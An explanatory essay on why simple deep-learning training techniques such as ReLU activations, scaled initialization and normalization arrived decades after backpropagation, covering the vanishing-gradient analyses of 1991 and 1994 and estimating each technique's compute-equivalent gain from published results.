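# Why simple deep learning training techniques arrived so late, and what they were worth

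## How networks learn by gradient descent, and why gradients vanish in deep ones

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The standard method for working out the adjustments, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986 through the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Networks of more than a few layers remained hard to train with it for more than twenty years. Between about 2010 and 2017, a handful of changes that made deep networks easy to train came into wide use.

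Most of these changes take a few lines of code. One replaces the function that each unit applies, another picks better-sized random starting values, and others rescale numbers inside the network or vary the size of the adjustments during training. Researchers already had the necessary mathematics in 1986. A student's thesis had described the main obstacle to training deep networks by 1991, and a journal paper analysed it again in 1994. The obstacle arises from multiplying many numbers together.

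### Units, weights and the loss

A network consists of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, its activation function. The usual choice in the early years was the sigmoid, or logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Take a unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25. Its weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. That output is the unit's activation, and it becomes an input to other units. (Most units also add an adjustable constant to the sum, which makes no difference to what follows.)

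Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes in the previous layer's activations, and the last layer gives the answer. A network is deep when it has many layers between the data and the answer. Depth helps only if the activation function is nonlinear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, which a single layer could compute.

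Training adjusts the network's weights. This requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. A common loss is the sum of the squared differences between them.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Suppose one weight rises by a tiny amount while all the others stay as they are. The loss will change slightly, and the ratio of the two changes is the slope of the loss for that weight. The gradient is the full list of these slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

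new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a weight of 0.8, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.6. The learning rate sets the size of the step. If it is too large, the weights jump past good values, and if it is too small, training is very slow. Computing the slopes over the whole data set before every step would be slow, so practitioners usually estimate them from a mini-batch, a small random sample of perhaps a hundred examples. This method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the simplest optimizer. An optimizer is a rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Under SGD, a weight whose slope is close to zero hardly moves, even if it is far from a good value.

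Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Nudging each weight in turn and running the network again would also find them, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for one step. During the forward pass, the computer stores every activation. It then works backward from the loss, calculating how the loss depends on the last layer's activations, and uses that result to calculate how it depends on the activations of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. Each stage uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the slopes together. For example, if *b* changes three times as much as *a*, and *c* changes twice as much as *b*, then *c* changes six times as much as *a*.

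### One factor for every layer

The multiplication is where the trouble starts. Consider the thinnest possible network, with one unit per layer and three layers. Write x for the input, w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights, f for the activation function, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the weighted sums:

z₁ = w₁x, a₁ = f(z₁)

z₂ = w₂a₁, a₂ = f(z₂)

z₃ = w₃a₂, a₃ = f(z₃)

The loss E depends on a₃. How does it depend on w₁, the weight furthest from it? Let f′(z) stand for the slope of the activation function at z. A small change in a₂ changes z₃ by w₃ times as much, and this changes a₃ by f′(z₃) times as much again. Passing back through the third layer therefore multiplies the signal by f′(z₃)w₃, and passing back through the second multiplies it by f′(z₂)w₂. The whole slope is

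dE/dw₁ = dE/da₃ × f′(z₃)w₃ × f′(z₂)w₂ × f′(z₁)x

A deeper network adds more factors of the same form, one per layer, each the slope of an activation function times a weight.

The slope of the sigmoid at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). It peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and falls on either side, to about 0.10 at z = 2. With weights of 1, each layer therefore multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25, and ten layers multiply it by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The weights near the output get a usable gradient, but those ten layers earlier get one a million times smaller and stay close to their random starting values. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. Raising the learning rate does not solve it, because a rate large enough for the early layers would make the updates to the last layers far too large.

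Larger weights can make the gradient grow instead. A weight of 6 times a slope of 0.25 gives a factor of 1.5. Ten such factors multiply the signal by about 58, and fifty multiply it by more than 600 million. This problem, called the exploding gradient, makes training unstable because every step overshoots. The factor has to stay very close to 1, since even 0.9 leaves only about half of one percent of the signal after fifty layers. Choosing weights of 4, so that 4 × 0.25 is exactly 1, is not enough, because large weights also tend to produce large sums, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

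Real layers have many units, and the signal travels back along every path that connects an early weight to the loss. The slope is a sum of products, one for each path. The factor for a whole layer is a matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of units. The slope still shrinks or grows in the same way, but its size now also depends on the number of paths and how much their products cancel.

### The diagnoses of 1991 and 1994

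Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Investigations of dynamic neural networks"). He wanted to know why recurrent networks took so long to learn that an early input mattered for a much later output. A recurrent network handles a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activations back in at the next step, which gives it a kind of memory. To train one, a programmer can unfold it into a network with one layer for each time step, where all the layers share the same weights. A sequence of a hundred steps then becomes a network a hundred layers deep.

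Hochreiter wrote the error flowing back through the unfolded network as a sum over paths, each contributing a product of slopes and weights, and estimated the sum's typical size. He assumed random positive and negative weights with some average magnitude. He took the average slope to be 0.22, because the activations of sigmoid units in his experiments mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. His own networks started with weights of average magnitude 0.1, so the error along a single path is multiplied by about 0.022 at each step and falls to around one part in 10¹⁵ after nine steps.

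Adding units adds paths, but the total error grows more slowly than the number of paths. With sixteen units, the number of paths grows sixteenfold at each step, but about half of them carry a negative sign, so most of the sum cancels and the total grows only about fourfold. Multiplying 0.022 by four gives 0.088, so the error still shrinks to less than a tenth at each step. If the average weight is 1 instead of 0.1, the factor is 0.88 for sixteen units and rises above 1 with more than about twenty. Whether the error vanishes or explodes therefore depends on both the size of the weights and the number of units. Hochreiter also noted that large weights drive units towards 0 or 1, where the slope is smaller than his average, so the estimates for large weights are too high.

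Hochreiter concluded that the product falls or rises exponentially, and that gradient descent can hold it near 1 only with great difficulty and a very small learning rate. Weights normally started near zero, which made the product tiny from the beginning and the learning phase correspondingly long. He also saw the opposite failure. When he held parts of a network fixed, weights elsewhere often grew until they overflowed the computer's number format. He suggested either shortening the input sequence, so that the error had less far to travel, or building the network so that all its weights entered the gradient at roughly the same magnitude. The second idea describes much of what happened after 2010 fairly well. Hochreiter tried a version of it in 1991 with special memory units that carried the error back at constant size, work that led to the LSTM (long short-term memory) network of 1997. He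 tested on Sun workstations, where some runs took up to a week, and wrote that limited computing time had kept him from comparing algorithms as fully as he wanted.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) studied the same problem in terms of memory in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. They asked what a network must do to store one bit of information, and how that affects its gradient. In their minimal test task, the class of a sequence depends only on its first few values, the rest is random noise, and the network must give the class at the end. A single recurrent unit can do this. If the unit feeds its output back to itself with a weight above 1, it has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and the sign of its activation stores the bit, which small amounts of noise cannot flip.

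Gradient descent had trouble finding even this solution. On 20-step sequences in which three steps were informative, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. When Bengio and his co-authors lengthened the sequences while keeping the noise and starting weight fixed, success became extremely rare.

They then proved that the same problem affects any system that stores a bit robustly, meaning that it sits near a stable state which pulls it back after small disturbances. In such a system, the influence of the state at time 0 on the state at time t shrinks towards zero as t grows, and so does the gradient. This happens because the pull back to the stable state wipes out the effect of small changes, which is what the gradient measures. Outside the region where the system is pulled back, small disturbances grow and the bit is lost to noise.

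Their single unit used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 whose slope at zero is 1. With a feedback weight of 1.25, the unit settles at an activation of about 0.71, where the slope of tanh is about 0.50. Each step therefore multiplies the gradient by 1.25 × 0.50, or about 0.62. After twenty steps, less than one ten-thousandth of the gradient remains, even though the weight is above 1.

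Bengio and colleagues claimed that gradient descent becomes less and less efficient at training recurrent networks as the gap between cause and effect widens, not that such training is impossible. They mostly tried other search methods. Simulated annealing, which makes random moves and gradually accepts fewer of those that increase the loss, did well on all three of their test problems but needed about ten times as much training as any other method. Setting a separate step size for each weight from the local curvature of the loss consistently beat plain backpropagation, but it also got worse as the sequences grew longer.

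Both works concern recurrent networks, but the derivation above requires only a long chain of layers. Hochreiter wrote that an error can travel far either around the loops of a recurrent network or through a correspondingly large number of layers in a feedforward network, which has no loops. Bengio and colleagues concluded more cautiously that related problems "may occur in deep feedforward networks", since an unfolded recurrent network is a very deep feedforward network with shared weights. The sharing makes some difference, because a recurrent network multiplies by the same weights at every step, and a factor slightly off 1 compounds with nothing to offset it. In an ordinary deep network, each layer has its own weights, so a designer can set the size of each layer's factor separately.

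The diagnosis was still current in 2013. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, a follow-up to the 1994 analysis, again traced the difficulty to the product of matrices. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) still described vanishing and exploding gradients as widely known issues and credited the 1994 paper with the details. Between those two papers, much of machine learning had moved to kernel methods, which do not need deep networks.

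Some thirty years later, *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies* tested the common belief that networks learn long-range dependencies poorly if their gradients vanish or explode during training. Its experiment, on more than 40,000 recurrent networks, found evidence against that belief. It also found that the stable-state analysis of 1994 does not give the full picture. These findings cast doubt on the empirical claim that a network fails to learn when its gradient shrinks, but not on the arithmetic of the product. The experiment covered only recurrent networks, so it does not settle the matter for deep feedforward ones. Still, it is a reason to train networks with and without a technique and compare them, rather than credit the technique with a large benefit simply because it makes gradients larger.

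### Measuring what a technique is worth

Such comparisons need a common unit. If one technique raises accuracy on a test by two points and another lowers the loss on a different test by 0.05, it isn't obvious which improvement is bigger. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting improvements into computing power and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C′ to perform as well as the new method does with compute C, the gain is C′/C.

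If the old method needs 200 hours on a given machine to reach the loss that the new one reaches in 100, the compute-equivalent gain is 2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the same convention.

Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for improvements made after main training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but it works equally well for changes to training itself. They warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks, while many techniques help only on some.

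Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain from a technique as a function of compute rather than a fixed number, so the same technique may help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. They compared LSTMs with transformers, the attention-based networks introduced in 2017 that current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A single figure for a scale-dependent improvement like this means little unless the amount of compute is also given.

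For the techniques of 2010 to 2017, the ratio may also have no finite value. If a twenty-layer network does not train at all with the old method, no amount of compute will let the old method match the new one. One can instead compare against the best network the old method could train, probably a shallower one, but that comparison will give a different answer.

### The techniques and their dates

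Several of the techniques act directly on the factors in the product. Nair and Hinton's *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010) helped popularize the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that sets negative inputs to zero and has a slope of 1 for positive ones. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, published the same year, Glorot and Bengio scaled the random starting weights according to the number of connections at each layer. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues added each block's input to its output, giving the signal a path back that multiplies it by 1.

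Normalization rescales the activations inside the network to a standard size. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the batch version, and *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced the layer version.

Other techniques change how training uses the gradient and leave the network unchanged. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. *SGDR* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016) lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) argues for warmup, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training.

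| Technique | Paper that spread it | Year | Years since 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | Nair and Hinton | 2010 | 24 |
| Scaled starting weights | Glorot and Bengio | 2010 | 24 |
| Adam | Kingma and Ba | 2014 | 28 |
| Batch normalization | Ioffe and Szegedy | 2015 | 29 |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues | 2015 | 29 |
| Layer normalization | Ba and colleagues | 2016 | 30 |
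| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Loshchilov and Hutter | 2016 | 30 |
| Warmup | Goyal and colleagues | 2017 | 31 |

The years show when each technique began to spread, which is partly a matter of judgement. Several had earlier versions that few people used. Still, even the earliest techniques in the table began to spread 24 years after backpropagation became widely known and 19 years after Hochreiter's thesis. How much was each technique worth? Why did such simple changes take so long? If they could go unused for decades, how likely is it that similar techniques are still unused today?

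## Rectified linear units

Before 2010, most networks used the sigmoid or the tanh function. Both curves flatten out when the weighted sum is large, whether positive or negative, whereas the ReLU is flat only for negative sums.

### Three functions and their slopes

| Function | Formula | Slope | Largest slope | Slope at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
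| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 1 − tanh²(z) | 1 | 0.07 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 if z > 0, 0 if z < 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Its maximum slope is 1, four times the sigmoid's, but it is that steep only at z = 0. At z = 1 the slope is 0.42, and ten layers of units at that point multiply the gradient by less than 0.0002.

A ReLU turns a weighted sum of 3 into 3 and a weighted sum of −3 into 0. The bend at zero lets a network compute functions that no weighted sum can. For example, max(0, z) + max(0, −z) gives the absolute value of z. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) explain in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that any given input makes some units active and leaves the rest at zero, and the output is then a linear function of the input, computed along the paths through active units. A different input can activate a different set of units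 and so produce a different linear function. The ReLU also takes little compute, since it needs no exponentials.

### What a slope of 1 fixes

An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so each layer's factor f′(z)w reduces to the weight w. If the weights are 1, the gradient passes back through any number of active ReLUs unchanged.

The weights can still shrink or enlarge the gradient. Along a path of ten active units, weights of 0.5 reduce it to about a thousandth of its size, and weights of 2 multiply it by 1,024. Glorot and colleagues correctly claimed only that the activation function does not cause vanishing on such paths. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) overstated the benefit in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* when they wrote that vanishing gradients do not exist along paths of active units, however deep the network.

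Inactive units are a second source of shrinkage, because they pass nothing back. With random starting weights, about half the units output zero. For example, a network might have 100 units per layer and starting weights with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an activation function, the signal's average squared size would stay constant from layer to layer, because each unit receives 100 contributions and 100 × 0.1² = 1. ReLUs remove about half of the contributions, so the squared size halves at every layer. After twenty layers, the signal is about a thousandth of its original size.

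*Rectifiers*, a set of lecture slides by Fleuret, describes a variant that avoids this loss. Each unit outputs both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), which preserves the size of the signal in both directions but doubles the number of activations. The usual remedy is to use larger starting weights, which adds no activations.

### How the ReLU came into use

Alston Householder used the rectified linear function in a model of nerve fibres in 1941, and Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a network for vision in 1969. Its revival began with *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009), which studied convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image and then pool the results, for instance by averaging neighbouring outputs. A filter that detects edges may give +3 where dark turns to light and −3 where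 light turns to dark. These average to 0, the same as for a blank wall. Taking absolute values first makes the average 3, and applying a ReLU first makes it 1.5. Jarrett and his colleagues tried both kinds of rectification and found that rectification was critical to good recognition. They suspected that sigmoid and tanh units explained the poor results of earlier convolutional networks. Their argument concerned cancellation during pooling and did not depend on vanishing gradients.

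Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, arrived at the same function in a different way. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a two-layer network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct its input. Researchers stacked these machines for layer-wise pre-training, the 2006 method of training layers one at a time before ordinary training with backpropagation. Each feature detector in such a machine was either on or off, and Nair and Hinton wanted each one to convey more than that. They imagined replacing it with infinitely many copies that share the same weights, where each copy needs a slightly larger input than the last to switch on. The expected number of active copies is very close to log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the input to the detector. This curve, called softplus, looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and a ReLU with added noise is a fast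 approximation to it.

Nair and Hinton tested the new units on NORB, a set of images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. With one layer of 4,000 units and no pre-training, ReLUs had an error rate of 17.8%, against 23.0% for binary units. Pre-training lowered the error to 16.5% for ReLUs and 18.7% for binary units, so ReLUs without pre-training did better than binary units with it. With two pre-trained layers, the error was 15.2% for ReLUs and 18.8% for binary units. Convolutional networks using sharper images had already reached 7.2% on NORB. Nair and Hinton also tested whether the networks could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The ReLU networks scored higher, but they judged the results too variable for a firm conclusion.

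Glorot and colleagues then compared ReLU and tanh networks directly, with and without pre-training. The networks had three layers of 1,000 units, except on NORB, where they reused Nair and Hinton's two-layer design. These were the test errors:

| Data | ReLU, pre-trained | ReLU, random start | Tanh, pre-trained | Tanh, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.57% |
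| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 49.96% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 52.62% |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 32.86% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 36.46% |
| NORB (toys) | 16.46% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 19.29% |

Glorot and colleagues concluded that pre-training brings almost no improvement to ReLU networks. Their results on NISTP and NORB, which had by far the most training images, support this, but pre-training still helped a little on the two smaller sets. When they hid most of the NORB labels, pre-training helped ReLU networks a great deal, and its advantage disappeared only as they restored the labels. It also helped on restaurant reviews, where they had 10,000 with ratings and 300,000 without.

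*What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up written in 2011 but not posted until 2016, cites other results that also suggest that pre-training adds little once a network has suitable nonlinearities. The ReLU does not fully explain this. Maas and colleagues noted that in speech recognition, where sigmoid-type units were standard, randomly initialized networks already matched pre-trained ones if they had enough labelled data.

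*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the paper on the image classifier AlexNet, reported the result that reached the widest audience. A four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 about six times faster than the same network with tanh. The two networks do almost the same arithmetic at each step, so this is a compute-equivalent gain of about 6. It measures only how fast one small network fits its training data, not how accurate the network is on new images.

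Speech researchers soon confirmed the benefit on much larger data sets. Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013), in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, trained networks of up to twelve hidden layers (layers between the data and the answer) from random starting weights and got fewer word errors than with sigmoid units. Maas and colleagues used 300 hours of recorded telephone calls and kept everything except the activation function as plain as possible, with no pre-training. They measured the percentage of words that the system got wrong:

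| Hidden layers | Tanh | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7% | 25.7% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 24.4% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 23.6% | 23.7% |

The four-layer tanh network had 1.76 times as many weights as the two-layer ReLU network and still did slightly worse. Since every network made the same two passes through the data, the compute-equivalent gain from ReLU here was probably at least 1.8.

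It is less clear why ReLUs won. Maas and colleagues argued that ReLU networks gained more from extra depth because their gradients didn't vanish. But in their results, a third layer cut the error by 1.3 points for both functions. Only the fourth layer helped the ReLU networks more, cutting their error by 0.8 points compared with 0.5 for the others. The networks in these comparisons were also shallow, except for those of Zeiler and colleagues, and gradients are unlikely to vanish when they are products of only three or four factors.

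Glorot and colleagues suggested that sparsity helps. Between 68% and 83% of the activations in their trained ReLU networks were exactly zero. They trained 200 networks on MNIST with different degrees of sparsity and found that accuracy held up until about 85% of the activations were zero. This shows that a network can tolerate sparsity, but not that sparsity improves it.

### Dead units, uncentred outputs and the corner at zero

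The most obvious risk of the ReLU is that a unit may stop responding permanently. If a large update makes a unit's weighted sum negative for every training example, its slope is zero for all of them, so its weights receive no gradient and stop changing. The unit can recover only if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs enough. High learning rates make such dead units more common.

Maas and colleagues tested a fix, the leaky ReLU, which outputs 0.01z instead of 0 for negative z. An inactive unit then has a slope of 0.01 and can still learn, if slowly. The networks converged slightly faster, but their final error rates stayed within 0.1 points of those of the plain ReLU. This may be because there were few dead units to revive. In the last hidden layer of the plain ReLU network, the average unit was active on 11% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A unit that never responded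 would lie almost three standard deviations below the average, so that layer cannot have had many. The network had four layers and a carefully chosen learning rate, and the problem could well be worse in deeper networks or with larger steps.

ReLU outputs are also never negative, so their average is above zero. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the error signal passed back to the unit times the input on that weight. If no input is negative, a single example pushes all of the unit's weights in the same direction, and training has to zigzag when some should rise and others fall. The sigmoid has the same flaw, but tanh does not. To correct it, Glorot and colleagues multiplied the outputs of half their units by −1, which brought each layer's average back to about zero, so we can't tell from their results how a plain ReLU would have done. Maas and colleagues describe no such step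 and still report a clear gain over tanh, so the flaw was not decisive, at least in shallow networks. Normalization layers later gave designers a more general way to control the average.

The missing derivative at zero was harmless. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so it has no defined value there, and Nair and Hinton set it to 0. A weighted sum is rarely exactly zero, and either value would work if it were. Glorot and colleagues tested whether a smooth curve would train better, using softplus on NORB with different degrees of rounding. The error fell steadily as the corner sharpened, from 17.68% for ordinary softplus to 16.40% for the ReLU. Hard zeros did no damage as long as some units in each layer stayed active, although the researchers had thought they might block the gradient.

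### GELU, Swish and the choice today

Later alternatives to the ReLU brought back a smooth curve, though with a different shape from softplus. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed the GELU, z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below z. They derived it as the average output of a unit that randomly keeps its input or replaces it with zero, and is more likely to keep larger inputs. The GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, and for large inputs of either sign it is almost the same as the ReLU. They reported improvements over the ReLU on all the vision, language and speech tasks they tried. The language models BERT and GPT used it.

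Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found Swish through an automated search. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, they had a program combine simple mathematical operations into candidate functions and train small networks with them. The function that gave the best accuracy was Swish, z × σ(βz), where β is a constant or a number that the network learns. Swish resembles the ReLU when β is large and is the straight line z/2 when β = 0. Some candidates in a large search will do well by luck, so they also tested Swish in larger networks. They reported that it consistently did better than the ReLU, although others had tuned the networks' designs and settings for the ReLU.

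Elfwing and colleagues had already introduced Swish with β = 1 before the search found it, according to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). The GELU is also close to Swish with β = 1.702, an approximation listed in *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions. Researchers working from different ideas therefore reached nearly the same curve as a program that used no such ideas. This suggests there may be little left to gain from changing the shape of the curve alone.

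Designers still choose between activation functions. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) replaces every ReLU with the GELU in a network that learns to play Atari games, on the grounds that letting small negative values through gives a more stable gradient. It also changes the network in other ways, so the overall score does not measure what the GELU contributes. Many current language models use Swish within a gated unit called SwiGLU, which changes the structure of the layer as well as the activation function. The speech results give some sense of how much the activation function matters by itself. Moving from tanh to the ReLU removed about two points of error, and moving from the ReLU to its leaky version changed almost nothing.

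## Setting the starting weights

Starting weights have to be random. If they were all equal, every unit in a layer would compute the same output and receive the same gradient, so the units would stay identical. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes random initialization as key to breaking this symmetry. An initialization rule then only sets how widely the random values spread. The right spread depends on fan-in, the number of inputs each unit receives. ReLU networks need larger weights to make up for the signal that inactive units remove.

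### The variance of a weighted sum

Take a unit with n inputs and the weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose the weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero. Squaring y gives n terms of the form wᵢ²xᵢ² and many cross terms such as 2w₁w₂x₁x₂. The cross terms average out to zero, because w₁w₂ is positive as much as it is negative. Each of the n squared terms has an average of Var(w) × E[x²], where Var(w) is the variance of the weights and E[x²] is the mean square of the inputs. Therefore

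Var(y) = n × Var(w) × E[x²]

The sum has the same typical size as the inputs if n × Var(w) = 1, so the weights should have a variance of 1/n, or a standard deviation of 1/√n. A unit with 100 inputs needs a standard deviation of 0.1, and a unit with 10,000 inputs needs 0.01.

With ReLUs, the inputs x are the positive parts of the sums in the layer below and keep half of their mean square, so

Var(y) = ½ × n × Var(w) × Var(y in the layer below)

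The signal now keeps its size if the weight variance is 2/n.

In a network with 512 ReLUs in every layer and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by ½ × 512 × 0.0001 = 0.0256, and its size by the square root of that, 0.16. After ten layers the signal is about 10⁻⁸ of its original size. Increasing only the standard deviation of the starting weights, by about six times to 0.0625 (a variance of 2/512), makes the factor exactly 1.

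The gradient follows a similar equation in the backward pass, with fan-out, the number of units each unit feeds, in place of fan-in. When all layers have the same width, one choice of weight variance keeps both the signal and the gradient steady.

This works for the ReLU but not for every activation function. *Training Deep Models*, a set of lecture slides from the Czech Technical University in Prague, gives a general formula for the weight variance that keeps the forward signal steady. It is 1/(nη), where η is the mean square of the function's output when the weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution. For the ReLU, η is 0.5, which gives 2/n again. For the sigmoid, it is about 0.29, which gives 3.4/n. But the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so in layers of equal width these weights multiply the squared size of the gradient by at most 3.4 × 0.25², or 0.21. The gradient therefore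 loses more than half its size at every layer, even though the forward signal holds steady. Still larger weights would push the sums into the flat parts of the curve. Good starting weights were therefore worth more once networks had a suitable activation function.

### From LeCun to Glorot

Fan-in scaling was in use soon after backpropagation became popular. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten zip codes, and drew its starting weights from a range that depended on fan-in. The exact formula is uncertain. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022, he found the range printed in the paper as "2 4 / F", where F is the fan-in. He guessed that the paper's file had lost a decimal point and a square root, and that the formula was 2.4/√F.

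The square root makes a large difference. With it, the weights of a unit with 25 inputs are spread evenly between −0.48 and 0.48, and they multiply the signal by about 1.4 before the activation function acts. Without it, the range is −0.096 to 0.096 and the factor is about 0.28. The network had only a few layers, so neither factor would have compounded much across them.

*Efficient BackProp*, a 1998 training guide by LeCun and others, recommended the 1/n rule. Yang and Hu (2020) note in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that it is also called "Lecun" initialization. So the forward half of the calculation was in print at least twelve years before the paper usually credited with scaled starting weights.

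*Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) added the backward pass to the analysis of starting weights. It treated the activation function as a straight line, which is roughly true of tanh near zero. Keeping the forward signal at the same scale across layers then requires a weight variance of 1/fan-in, and keeping the gradient at the same scale requires 1/fan-out, where fan-in and fan-out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. In a layer with 800 inputs and 200 outputs, these variances are 0.00125 and 0.005. Glorot and Bengio compromised on 2/(fan-in + fan-out), which gives 0.002. This is called Xavier initialization, after Glorot's first name.

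They reported substantially faster convergence. Fleuret quotes one of their results in *Parameter initialization*. On Shapeset, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, a five-layer tanh network with the new starting weights had a test error of 50.47%, against 59.47% for a support vector machine, a kernel method. The result made a good case for deep networks without layer-wise pre-training, but it does not measure what the starting weights contributed, because the two models have almost nothing in common.

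### The factor of 2

Xavier initialization doesn't account for a ReLU removing half of the signal. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) corrects for this, which gives the 2/n rule. It also shows that the compromise between fan-in and fan-out is unnecessary. One layer's fan-out is generally the next layer's fan-in, so if every layer follows the backward rule, the errors in the forward signal cancel from layer to layer, leaving only the ratio between the widths at the two ends of the network.

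Many image networks still drew their starting weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, as AlexNet had, and those with more than about eight convolutional layers were hard to train. The team behind VGG, a family of image networks from 2014, worked around this by training a shallower network first and using its weights to start a deeper one. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated how much a standard deviation of 0.01 weakened the gradient in a VGG network with ten convolutional layers. After passing back from the tenth layer to the second, the gradient was about 1/17,000 of the size it would have had under their own rule for setting the weights.

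They then compared their rule with Xavier initialization in ReLU networks of three depths, trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Layers | Xavier | He |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33.90% error | 33.82% error |
| 22 | trains | trains, and starts improving earlier |
| 30 | stalls completely | trains |

*On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (2017) calculated that under Xavier initialization, the variance of the signal in such networks is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ at layer 22 and 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at layer 30, roughly 250 times smaller. The decline is steady, so the only special thing about the layers between 22 and 30 is that somewhere among them the gradient became too small for this training procedure.

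The compute-equivalent gain of the factor of 2 was therefore close to 1 at 14 layers, and had no finite value at 30, where the network did not train without it. But even with the factor, the 30-layer network had an error of 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer one. He and colleagues acknowledged that they had made very deep networks trainable but not useful. They attributed most of their lead over VGG to training from scratch, which the rule made possible. Their error was 6.51% against VGG's 7.1%, on a more lenient measure that allows five guesses per image. But they did not test this explanation by changing only the starting weights, and their network also differed from VGG's in other ways.

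### How far starting weights can go alone

In 2013 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues had already argued that people underrated plain gradient descent because they started it from badly chosen weights. They combined well-scaled random weights with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, and trained deep and recurrent networks that had seemed to need more elaborate optimizers. Badly initialized networks failed to train even with momentum, and well-initialized ones did markedly worse without well-tuned momentum.

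*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) identified a gap in the variance rules, which preserve a signal's size only on average over all directions. A random layer might scale half of the directions by 1.2 and the other half by 0.75, which leaves the average squared size almost unchanged. After many such layers, a few directions have grown enormously and nearly all the others have shrunk to almost nothing, so a gradient passing back through the network loses most of its information even though its expected size is right.

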